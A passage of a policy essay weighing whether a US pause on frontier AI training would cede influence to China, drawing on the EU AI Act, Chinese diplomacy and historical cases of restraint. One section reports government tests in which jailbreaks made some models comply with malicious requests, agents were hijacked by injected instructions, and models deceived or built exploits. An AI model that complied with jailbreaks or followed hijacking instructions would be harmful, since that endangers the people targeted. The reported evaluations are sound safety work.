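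A government that buys an American package doesn't automatically adopt American norms, though. It can still censor what runs on the servers. But it then depends on American suppliers for repairs and upgrades, and Washington has to decide what to ask for in return.

### Can the EU set rules without the leading models?

The EU is a good test of how far market access can set norms, because it has few other sources of influence. By Lambert and Brand's count, the share of new derivatives built on European models fell from 58% in January 2024 to 4% in February 2026. In that period the EU adopted its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024.

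The Act applies to any company that places an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses a *systemic risk*, and its developer must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Fines for breaking these rules can reach 3% of worldwide turnover.

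Companies have reason to follow these rules outside Europe, even though they could ignore them there. Training a frontier model twice is expensive, and a safety test covers the same model wherever the company sells it. Legal scholars use the term *Brussels effect* for companies following EU rules worldwide because keeping two versions would cost more.

There is some evidence of this in AI. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. Their signatures don't show how much they changed their practices, however, because several of them already published safety policies similar to what the code asks for. The frontier companies had shaped the EU's idea of good practice by the time it published the code.

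The EU's influence also has clear limits. Meta refused to sign the EU's AI code of practice, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Companies can also withhold products from the EU, as Meta did in 2024 with a new set of models, blaming unpredictable regulation. The EU AI Act exempts military AI and most research on models that are not yet on the market, so it does little to regulate what labs do before release.

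The EU has also struggled to keep to its own timetable. Duties for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying most of them by up to 16 months. European standards bodies had fallen behind in writing the technical standards that companies could follow to comply, and companies had complained about the burden.

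The AI Act shows that a government can influence frontier developers that want to sell in its market, but it may not get all the rules it wants, because those developers can lobby, delay or leave.

### What has Chinese diplomacy achieved?

China has spent three years proposing ways to govern AI internationally. It announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a China-sponsored resolution that linked AI to sustainable development and national sovereignty. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and published a 13-point action plan that called the UN the "main channel" for AI governance. Basu (2026) argues in *China's Pivot on Global AI* that Beijing used to rely on exporting equipment and its standards, and now also wants to rewrite the norms.

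On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). People's Daily Online's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental body, headquartered in Shanghai, that is meant to promote international cooperation and global governance so that AI is beneficial, safe and fair. The article mentions no power to make binding rules.

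*World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports 12 founders from Asia and 10 from Africa, and names six others: Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Russia, Belarus and Serbia. That makes 28, and China is presumably the 29th. On that count, the United States and every EU member stayed out. The founders include two large democracies that are not among China's usual partners, Brazil and Indonesia, but about 85% of the UN's members did not sign.

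Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed the institutions China proposed. The signing two months later weakens that claim. He is more convincing in his broader point that many developing countries use Chinese products and attend Chinese seminars without accepting China's view of how states should control technology. Joining WAICO may not mean they accept that view either.

China also offers practical help. *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (Li, 2026) reports that President Xi Jinping called for countries to coordinate their governance rules and technical standards at the conference that followed the signing. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, AI cooperation centres with six regional and international groupings, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. The training averages 1,000 places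 a year for the whole developing world, which could help a small ministry with few AI specialists but is unlikely to determine which chatbot people use. Wang and Siler-Evans doubt that even active embassy diplomacy has much effect on that choice.

American diplomacy has moved in the other direction. In March 2024 the United States led a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which the General Assembly also adopted by consensus. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, however, Vice President JD Vance treated safety concerns as an obstacle to winning the AI race, and the United States declined to sign the summit declaration, which China signed. That September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international governance of AI. At the New Delhi summit in 2026, the American delegation promoted American chips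 and models. Basu adds that the United States has cut the State Department's cyber diplomacy staff and left the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online.

A country has little say in norms written at meetings it has left. Training speed doesn't cause this loss of influence, and Washington could reverse it whether or not it slows AI training.

### What would each kind of slowdown change?

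Opponents of a training pause sometimes argue as if it would have the same effects as a deployment halt, which would withdraw models that people already use. The table compares a training pause, a deployment halt and a release delay.

| Route | Training pause | Release delay | Deployment halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Existing products stay on sale but improve little. The loss grows as Chinese models catch up. | New products reach customers late. Labs can release them quickly if they start losing customers. | Customers have to find other suppliers immediately, and many would choose Chinese ones. |
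| Market access | The United States can still set conditions for companies that want American customers. | No real change. | The government keeps its legal powers, but mostly foreign companies would be left to regulate. |
| Diplomacy | The United States can ask others for restraint with more credibility, but may have less to offer if its lead shrinks. | Other governments could get more time to test a model before release. | Countries that relied on American AI would have reason to distrust it. |

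Meta is the closest thing to a test of how a training pause or release delay would affect adoption, because it released few open models between early 2025 and early 2026. Over that year, its share of open-model traffic on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% to zero, although the data cover only the ten most used open models each month. Llama still accounted for about a tenth of new derivative models. Developers left it quickly where switching was easy, but more slowly where they had already built on it.

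Developers who left Meta's Llama could already get better open models, but during an American pause no Chinese model would beat the best American one until China had caught up. With a seven-month lead and no slowdown in China, a six-month pause would end before then. Customers who care mostly about price could leave earlier, since a cheap model only has to be good enough for their work. Some might also come back. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, first released in August 2025, had more downloads than Mistral's by March 2026, despite Mistral's long head start.

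A deployment halt would do far more damage. It would stop the sales that give American companies most of the market's revenue and leave the export programme with chips to offer but no models to run on them. Even a brief interruption gives rivals something to advertise. When the US briefly banned overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, Global Times used the ban to argue that US controls were not holding Chinese competitors back.

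China gained most of its influence while the United States led at the frontier and had not paused, so that lead was not enough to prevent those gains. Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads in the summer of 2025, and WAICO gained its 29 members a year later.

A pause could still do harm, because China might have gained much more if the American lead had been smaller. Capability does seem to have mattered among open models. On the tests Lambert and Brand used, the best Chinese models passed the best American ones in late 2024, and they overtook them in downloads about eight months later. The same could happen with paid models. Customers who pay Anthropic $2 to $4 for a task that a Chinese model would do for $0.50 or less presumably think they get better work. If a pause lasted long enough for Chinese models to do that work equally well, many of these customers would have little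 reason to keep paying the higher price.

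## Can a country that holds back still set the rules?

A country can hold back from a technology and still shape the rules for it. The United States did this with biological weapons and with anti-satellite missile tests, and the nuclear test ban of 1963 followed an earlier halt in testing that had broken down. But rivals don't always accept or obey the rules. The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons but secretly kept developing them, and China and Russia voted against the American proposal on anti-satellite tests.

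### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks and would limit its research to defence. He had ordered the first review of chemical and biological weapons policy in over 15 years, according to the *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969). After six months, officials concluded that biological weapons offered no compelling military advantage. Nixon also warned of their "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences".

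The programme he ended had produced working weapons after 25 years. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* describes a stockpile of five microbes and two toxins, including anthrax and botulinum. The Army had loaded them into bomblets and spray tanks, which it stored in refrigerated bunkers and vans. But the United States kept its nuclear weapons, so it could still deter a germ attack.

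Nixon's announcement was meant to prepare the way for the Senate to ratify the 1925 Geneva Protocol, an agreement against chemical and biological warfare, and a new UN convention, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian. Britain had already drafted such a convention, so the idea didn't start with American restraint. Still, a ban would have been much harder to negotiate while the United States was stockpiling anthrax. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons, opened for signature in April 1972.

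The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed the convention and then expanded its own biological weapons programme, hiding much of it inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992, under Boris Yeltsin.

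Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement. The United States had kept its word but could not prove this to people who expected it to cheat.

### Nuclear tests

The Soviet Union made the first move to halt nuclear testing, offering on 31 March 1958 to stop if the United States and Britain stopped too. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes "many hurried tests" over the next seven months, before the halt began. The halt lasted from November 1958 to September 1961, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. All three countries gave up test explosions but kept their weapons and the scientists who designed them.

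According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Department wanted President John F. Kennedy to resume testing because they believed the halt in nuclear testing was delaying weapons development and endangering national security. Kennedy and his Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, were uneasy about abandoning the halt. Then the Soviet Union, which had proposed it, ended it. In October 1961 the Soviets set off a 50-megaton bomb, more than three times as powerful as the 15-megaton American test mentioned in ADST (2016), an archive of American diplomatic history.

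The United States resumed testing two weeks after the Soviet Union did, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty*. Those first tests were underground, however, and the United States did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962, which gave the Soviet Union a head start of more than seven months in atmospheric testing. That delay was a real drawback of the halt, and it would have been shorter if the United States had been readier to restart.

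Talks on a permanent test ban had stalled over inspections. A small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismometer, so American negotiators wanted inspectors on Soviet territory. Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would spy and might discover that their country had far fewer deliverable nuclear weapons than it claimed. In September 1961 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed banning only tests in the atmosphere, which other countries could detect from a distance. The Soviet government had just resumed such tests and said it would accept only a complete ban, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*.

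In June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Two months later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. Moscow had refused a similar offer two years earlier. According to Atomic Archive, another 113 countries have since joined the treaty.

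Restraint only partly explains this. According to Atomic Archive, renewed testing alarmed the public about radioactive fallout, and public pressure forced governments to negotiate. The treaty also left both superpowers free to test underground. The State Department, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, concedes that the treaty "did not have much practical effect on the development of nuclear weapons". But it did make testing more expensive, which helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries.

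Each side checked the other with its own instruments. Underground tests in both countries sometimes released radioactive gas that drifted across borders. The National Security Archive (2013) published documents on these leaks and describes an agreement that spared both superpowers public criticism over possible breaches. A side that detected a violation therefore might not complain about it.

### Anti-satellite missile tests

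In a destructive direct-ascent test, a country launches a missile from Earth to destroy one of its own satellites, and the debris endangers everyone else's satellites. Russia's test in November 2021 produced at least 1,500 trackable pieces and forced the crew of the International Space Station to take shelter, according to Asia Times' *US aims to ban anti-satellite missile tests* (2022). Samson and Brett count 2,773 pieces still in orbit from all countries' tests in *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026). Roughly nine-tenths of them come from a single Chinese test in 2007, based on an estimate in the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*.

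On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris said that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. The United States gave up very little by making this pledge. It formalised what had been implicit American policy since the country shot down a satellite in 2008, according to SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022). The Carnegie Endowment (2022) points out that the wording still allows the United States to fire missiles at simulated targets in orbit, so it could keep developing the weapon without making debris.

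Other countries soon made the same pledge, bringing the total to 37, including the United States, by October 2023, according to Sooi's *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (2023). On 7 December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling on all states to make the commitment (*Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing*, 2022). The resolution, which the United States drafted, is not legally binding. China and Russia voted against it and India abstained, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests*.

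The size of that majority is a little misleading. Only the United States, China, Russia and India have ever shown that they can destroy a satellite this way, and every country that copied the American pledge gave up something it had never shown it could do. The number of countries making the pledge has also nearly stopped growing. The Secure World Foundation's *Space Sustainability and Policy* lists 38 as of early 2025.

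China called the initiative a "cheat move". Its diplomats argued that the United States had already tested its missile, so it no longer needed more tests, and that it was using arms control as a cover for seeking an advantage. They wanted a legally binding treaty, and China and Russia have long promoted a draft that would ban weapons in orbit. According to Common Dreams' *Accusing China of Weapon Test, Trump Pentagon Marks Outer Space*, the United States rejects the draft because it doesn't adequately cover ground-based weapons and nobody could effectively verify it. Each side has proposed a rule that would allow weapons it already has. Yet China and Russia also signed a joint statement calling the pledge "a step in the right direction", so they didn't dispute that the tests were harmful.

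No country appears to have run such a test since Russia did in 2021, but the pledge may not be the reason. A Chinese expert told Sooi that countries with the capability have no need to demonstrate it again, and that international pressure and legal liability already discouraged them from testing.

Meanwhile, competition over other space weapons has continued. In September 2026 the United States confirmed that it had weapons in orbit. In late October China tested a kinetic weapon, which hits its target with a solid object, at an altitude of about 200 miles. CBS News' *Pentagon confirms China tested a space weapon* cites a Reuters report that the test left no debris field dangerous to other spacecraft. If the weapon destroyed nothing, the test did not break the rule that China had voted against.

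### Why the three cases turned out differently

The table compares what each country lost by holding back and how easily others could detect cheating. It also includes an American pause in frontier AI training.

| Case | What the country gave up | What it kept | How visible cheating is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1969 | A working arsenal that its own review considered of little military use | Nuclear weapons | Barely visible, because a weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine plant |
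| Nuclear tests, 1958 | Data from new explosions | Its nuclear arsenal and weapons laboratories | Easy to see in the atmosphere, hard to see for small underground tests |
| Anti-satellite tests, 2022 | Tests it had no plans to repeat | The missiles, and tests on simulated targets | Easy to see, because the debris shows up on radar |
| AI training pause | Progress in a technology with great commercial and possibly military value | Existing models and chips | A large data centre is easy to see, but what its chips are computing is not |

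The United States could safely hold back in 1969 and 2022 because its security didn't depend on what it gave up. The Soviet germ programme was a serious danger, but two decades of cheating did not leave the United States defenceless. These cases are evidence against the claim that a country loses its say over a technology as soon as it stops developing it. They aren't a test of the claim in the China argument that is harder to answer, that the United States would lose its lead by pausing, and its influence as a result. A defender of that claim can fairly reply that Nixon still had thousands of nuclear warheads to rely on.

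Rivals' behavior depended partly on whether other countries could detect violations. The Soviet Union cheated for about 20 years on the biological weapons ban, which nobody could check, but largely kept to the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, which other countries could monitor. Still, the certainty of detection did not stop it from openly ending an earlier halt in nuclear testing in 1961, although the United States could see that the halt was over and respond.

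Three selected cases can show that restraint can help start a norm, and that a norm doesn't guarantee that a rival will comply. They can't show how often restraint works, because countries that held back and got nothing in return are easier to overlook than famous treaties. Offers of mutual openness can also fail quickly. CNA's cases include President Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal of July 1955, which would have let the two superpowers fly over each other's territory to check for war preparations. The Soviet government rejected it two weeks later.

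### How AI is different

Like these technologies, AI can harm the country that develops it, and that favours restraint. Nixon feared uncontrollable consequences, much as Amodei fears a swarm of AI agents that nobody can stop. Debris from an American test could hit American satellites, which helps explain why the Pentagon was among the earliest supporters of the 2022 pledge. A country with its own reasons to stop is also easier to believe when it says it has stopped.

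Commercially, an AI pause differs greatly from these earlier cases. No industry depended on income from anthrax bomblets or nuclear tests. Satellite companies wanted anti-satellite tests to end, and by January 2025, 52 of them from 16 countries had signed a statement supporting the moratorium. OpenAI and Anthropic earn tens of billions of dollars a year from the technology that a pause would freeze. They could keep selling their existing models, but investors have paid for better ones. In 1961 the pressure to resume nuclear testing came mainly from lawmakers and the military. During an AI pause, pressure to resume would also come from shareholders, employees and customers, although some heads of AI companies now want a slower pace.

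Cheating on an AI pause would also be harder to detect than a nuclear explosion or a shattered satellite. A training run is computation inside a building, and the same chips can serve customers the next day. The closest comparison is with satellites in orbit, whose locations experts can track but whose capabilities and intended uses are much harder to establish, according to the Los Angeles Times' *There's a lack of transparency in what space weapons nations are pursuing* (2026). Without an agreed method of checking, a mutual pause would resemble the biological weapons ban more than the atmospheric test ban. Cheating could also harm the other side sooner, if a few months' lead in AI became decisive.

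The hurried tests of 1958 suggest that if governments announced a pause months in advance, AI companies would have a strong incentive to start their largest training runs before the deadline. A pause with little notice would avoid some of that rush but leave less time to agree on how to check compliance.

China could also repeat its objection to the 2022 pledge. A mutual freeze proposed by the leading country would preserve its lead, and Chinese officials could call it another cheat move. They would find that harder to say of a unilateral American pause, which would be more credible because the United States would be giving China time to catch up.

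A promise narrower than a pause would be closer to the American pledge that worked in 2022, which ruled out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. American AI companies could, for example, pledge never to test cyberattack agents with a live connection to the internet. They would give up little, as would other countries that copied the pledge, and the victims of a serious breach would often notice, as Hugging Face did. But labs could go on training more powerful models as fast as before, just as the United States and China went on developing space weapons.

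## How bad would a Chinese lead be, and compared with what?

A Chinese lead in AI would be worst if it gave the Chinese government an advantage that nobody could reverse. If other countries could catch up, the harm might be serious but limited, and a small reduction in the chance of an AI catastrophe could outweigh it. The China argument's fifth premise is that a Chinese lead would be worse than the danger a slowdown removes, so showing that the lead would be bad is not enough to establish it.

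### Repression, military power and norms

The most detailed recent case is Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026), published four months before the company's chief executive proposed a slowdown.

The first concern about a Chinese lead is repression. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to watch and arrest other people, which limits how much of the population they can control. Anthropic thinks powerful AI could remove that limit. In Xinjiang, Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications, and better models would make such a system cheaper and more widespread. China also exports these tools to other autocrats.

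An American lead doesn't prevent this harm, because a police force can automate surveillance with models several months behind the best ones. A Chinese lead would make it worse only if the newest models were much better at surveillance.

Anthropic's military argument depends more directly on timing. The Chinese armed forces are already buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and Anthropic expects new capabilities to reach the field in weeks rather than years. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and chain them into an attack by itself. With early access to the model, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have looked for flaws in American infrastructure before anyone had repaired them.

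Anthropic's paper ends with two scenarios for 2028. In the good one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and democracies set the norms. In the bad one, American models are still slightly ahead, but China adopts AI faster and sells cheap models and data centres around the world. American models therefore lead at the frontier even in the bad scenario, by a margin similar to the several months of 2026. That scenario is more useful as an argument for tighter export controls than as a description of what would happen if China overtook the United States.

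### Do Chinese models carry the Chinese state's norms?

Since August 2023, China has required generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Companies must register services that could influence public opinion before launching them, and they had registered 611 by November 2025, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer 10% to 60% of the time, while the others refused at most 2.8% of the time. Some answers were worse than refusals. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

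The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models weren't just worse at answering. But three of the four dated from 2023, and Pan and Xu caution that their comparison can't prove that regulation caused the refusals.

A newer experiment avoids part of this problem by varying the request instead of the model. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the activity was in Beijing or Shanghai than when it was in Washington, Atlanta or an invented town. They also refused to help with organising people more often than with criticism, even when the organising supported the government. Researchers have found a similar pattern in Chinese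 censorship of social media, which targets collective action more than complaints.

The comparison between countries was much less conclusive. Chinese models refused more often than non-Chinese models, and that gap was 18.4 percentage points wider for political requests than for other harmful requests. With only eight models, a difference that large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.243), and it disappeared when Liu and colleagues left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

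The language of the question also matters. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from the end of 2025, found that Moonshot's model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. A student in Nairobi who asks in English about Kenyan politics would probably notice no bias, though someone who asks about Taiwan might. These tests also measure only what Chinese rules require now, and if Chinese companies supplied most of the world's AI, their government could ask them to do more than that.

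American models also refuse political questions, but on different topics. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) measured DeepSeek's overall refusal rate on material from Wikipedia at 2.5–2.7%, between GPT-5's 1.2% and GPT-4.1's 3.9%. The topics DeepSeek refused included freedom of speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals.

An American lead wouldn't keep Beijing's views out of American models. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), a paper in *Nature*, links state control of the media to the output of commercial models, because models learn from text that governments have shaped. The models gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders when asked in Chinese than when asked the same questions in English. Osmonbekov's *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*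 (2026) reports this kind of difference in both GPT-4o and Claude Opus.

Sankar's fear that China's political constraints would become the world's standard therefore has some basis. So far, though, the restrictions mostly limit discussion of China to protect its government, and they are weakest in the languages most foreigners use.

### Are Chinese models easier to misuse?

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a *jailbreak* is a prompt designed to get around those refusals. The best-known comparison comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that, with a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times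 more likely than agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their users' tasks.

That gap is too big to dismiss, but the test covered only one Chinese developer's models from 2025. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* points out that CAISI ran the models from their downloadable weights instead of using DeepSeek's own service, so the results don't reflect any extra filters on that service. The Commerce Department was also hardly neutral. Its secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

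The results from 2026 are more mixed. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), Zhipu's model refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of the publicly available attacks for hijacking agents worked on it. But in ten tasks that didn't sound malicious, it never refused to develop working exploits, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. The sample was small, and CAISI again ran the model on its own servers.

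UK AISI and CAISI found a few weeks later that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive hacking either. They had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure what those models could do, so this test doesn't show which country's safeguards were better. Such evidence also arrives irregularly. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stayed inside the government for months.

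The essay *China won't win the AI race, but would it be much worse* looked for evidence that training a model to repeat official falsehoods also makes it better at deception, as some people suspect, and found none. In one comparison it cites, Zhipu's GLM-5 had the lowest deception rate, 14.5%, while OpenAI's two open-weight models had rates of 47% and 59%. The comparison included no other American models, so it is weak evidence about frontier American models.

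The 94% figure shouldn't be used to describe Chinese AI in general any more. But Chinese labs still appear to take fewer precautions. Anthropic says only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.

Open release probably matters more than any jailbreak score, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. If Chinese labs led and kept publishing their weights, the developer of the world's most capable model could not enforce any safeguards on it. The same would be true if a leading American lab published its weights. Anthropic thinks Chinese labs are starting to keep their best models closed, which would reduce this danger but give the Chinese government more control over who could use them.

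### Does the race have a finish line?

According to Transformer, the Biden officials who feared that China would reach AGI first also expected AGI to arrive soon and suddenly. They thought the winner would gain lasting dominance, known as a *decisive strategic advantage*. If they were right, reaching AGI a month after the winner could be as bad as reaching it ten years after.

The economist Jason Furman expects the very best AI models to matter to a shrinking group of users. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Who'll Win AI Race?*, he compares frontier models to cars that keep getting faster. A racing driver cares whether a car can do 400 or 500 miles an hour, but almost everyone else would be content with 100.

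Furman makes an exception for cybersecurity and some cutting-edge research, the uses that worry security officials most. Research could also widen a lead if AI systems start building their successors. His analogy is a good argument that a lead of a few months wouldn't decide who gains economically from AI, but a weaker argument that it wouldn't decide who gains militarily.

History gives some support to sceptics who doubt that a lead in AI would last. Winners of the nuclear and space races didn't keep their advantage for long, according to Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025). A sceptic writing for the Lowy Institute expects Chinese labs to follow closely if American labs build superintelligence, much as the United States failed to keep the atomic bomb to itself. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test. The writer allows for an exception if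 the advantage were immediately decisive. A country whose AI could disable its rival's weapons or computers within weeks could act before the rival caught up.

An AI race can be dangerous even if it has no finish line. Prasad and Welch, in *AI Race*, compare it to the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War, in which either side could always build more ships but neither could safely fall behind. They worry that if China caught up for a while but didn't expect to keep pace, Xi Jinping might think his chance to attack Taiwan would soon pass.

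That is a good reason to care about even a temporary loss of the lead. It is also a reason against trying to build a permanent lead. If Chinese leaders expected the United States to gain a decisive advantage in two years, they too would think they had little time left to act.

*Counter considerations on AI arms races* separates whether such an advantage is possible from whether racing for it is wise. A country can end an arms race more powerful than its rival and still be worse off than when it started. Believing that the race has an end point makes losing look much worse, but it doesn't show that racing is the best way to avoid losing.

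### What would China be leading in?

How bad a Chinese lead would be also depends on Bauschard's question of what a country has to lead in. Anthropic names four areas of competition: the most capable models, adoption at home, sales abroad and political stability. It considers the models most important but says faster adoption could make up for weaker ones, which would mean China could win without ever having the best models.

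A commenter on *China won't win the AI race, but would it be much worse* thinks most of the strategic gains from AI may come from automating industry, where China has a reasonable chance of coming out ahead. They also call the idea of a decisive advantage "tremendously underexamined". A six-month halt to frontier training would do little to the balance of power if industrial automation matters most, but it could matter enormously if superintelligence does. Politicians who warn that China will "win" rarely say whether they mean in industry or in superintelligence.

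### Would American control be much better?

The harm from a Chinese lead is how much worse the world would be if China led than if the United States did. It therefore depends on what American leaders would do with the same power.

*China won't win the AI race, but would it be much worse* argues that the United States might use AI badly too. It says that AI built in America could entrench an oligarchy, since the country's wealth is already shared so unequally, and that the US government also uses AI for hacking and war. It cites a Gallup poll in which both countries had negative net approval worldwide. One commenter adds that leaders of democracies have also spent their careers seeking power, and might use AI to keep it.

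These are fair objections to equating an American victory with a victory for democracy, but they don't make an American and a Chinese victory equally bad. American voters can still remove a government, and courts and newspapers can oppose it, while the Chinese Communist Party allows no rival to replace it. The essay, written by a citizen of an American ally, still favors an American victory on balance. But the difference shrinks if AI lets a small group in Washington or Silicon Valley escape those checks, and a reader who expects that has less reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one.

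The essay also suggests that the Communist Party's fear of losing power might make it quick to stop a rogue AI. But an engineer who found a problem in an American lab could warn the public, while one in China might be punished for doing so.

### The trade-off as a formula

A slowdown is worth it if

fall in the chance of catastrophe × cost of catastrophe > rise in the chance of a Chinese lead × cost of a Chinese lead

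Suppose a slowdown would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 3 percentage points and raise the chance of a Chinese lead by 15 points. The slowdown breaks even if a Chinese lead is 3/15, or one fifth, as bad as a catastrophe, and is worth it if a Chinese lead is less bad than that.

The fall in the chance of catastrophe has to be a net figure, so it would be smaller if Chinese labs were more careless in the lead than American ones. Censorship and repression belong under the harm from a Chinese lead instead. The formula leaves out other effects of a slowdown, such as delayed medical discoveries, which would count against slowing down.

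The formula can also account for the dispute over whether the race has a finish line, after which a lead would be lasting. Suppose a lasting Chinese lead would be 80% as bad as a catastrophe and a temporary one 5% as bad. If there is a 10% chance that the lead would be lasting, the expected harm is 12.5% of a catastrophe, and the slowdown in the example is worth it. The slowdown stops being worth it when that chance rises above 20%. At 30%, for example, the expected harm is 27.5% of a catastrophe.

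People can agree on some points and still reach opposite conclusions. In the table, a catastrophe counts as a harm of 1, and changes in probability are in percentage points. All the numbers are illustrative.

| What the reader believes | Fall in chance of catastrophe | Rise in chance of a Chinese lead | Cost of a Chinese lead | Gain against loss | Slow down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese lead would be bad but tolerable | 3 | 15 | 0.1 | 3 against 1.5 | Yes |
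| A Chinese lead would be half as bad as a catastrophe | 3 | 15 | 0.5 | 3 against 7.5 | No |
| It would be half as bad, but the US would probably stay ahead | 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 3 against 2 | Yes |
| It would be tolerable, but labs would waste the extra time | 0.5 | 15 | 0.1 | 0.5 against 1.5 | No |

The reader who most fears China can favour a slowdown, and one who fears it much less can oppose it.

### Racing against not racing

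One published simulation applies this kind of reasoning to AI powerful enough to transform the world. It gives human extinction a value of 0 and success by a careful international project a value of 1. Its author then chose these average values:

| Who builds it first | Chance of extinction | Value if humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| The United States, in a race | 10% | 0.95 |
| China, in a race | 20% | 0.80 |
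| China, after the United States drops out | 15% | 0.85 |

Racing does slightly better than dropping out, at 0.75 against 0.72, which surprised the author. Trying to persuade China to join an international project is a little worse than racing if the chance of success is 10%, and better if it is 20%. The averages imply that the two options break even at about 13%.

The simulation treats not racing as giving up, which makes China certain to get there first. Most supporters of a slowdown don't propose giving up. When the United States does race, it wins only slightly more than half the time, because the simulation draws the two countries' arrival dates separately from ranges that span decades. This win rate is pessimistic for a country with a lead and far more compute.

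The result depends heavily on both assumptions. If the United States won nine races in ten, racing would be worth 0.83. Suppose instead that it slowed down rather than dropping out, and that this halved its own chance of causing extinction to 5%. With the other original values unchanged, slowing down would beat racing as long as the United States had at least a 62% chance of winning. A slowdown much shorter than the American lead might meet that condition, but one that used up the whole lead probably wouldn't.

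The danger of AI itself matters even more. The author used low chances of extinction to reflect what a typical reader might believe, but personally puts them at about 60% with a race and 45% without one. With those estimates and the original values, racing is worth about 0.35 and dropping out about 0.47. Someone who accepts these estimates should prefer to let China go first, even though a future led by China is worth less in the simulation than one led by the United States.

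## Why would racing make a disaster more likely?

Racing makes an AI disaster more likely if developers can go faster by taking fewer precautions, and would rather take that risk than let a rival win. Most formal models of technology races support this. The models differ on whether a close race is more dangerous than an uneven one, and whether rivals are safer when they can see each other's progress.

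### How much safety can the leader afford?

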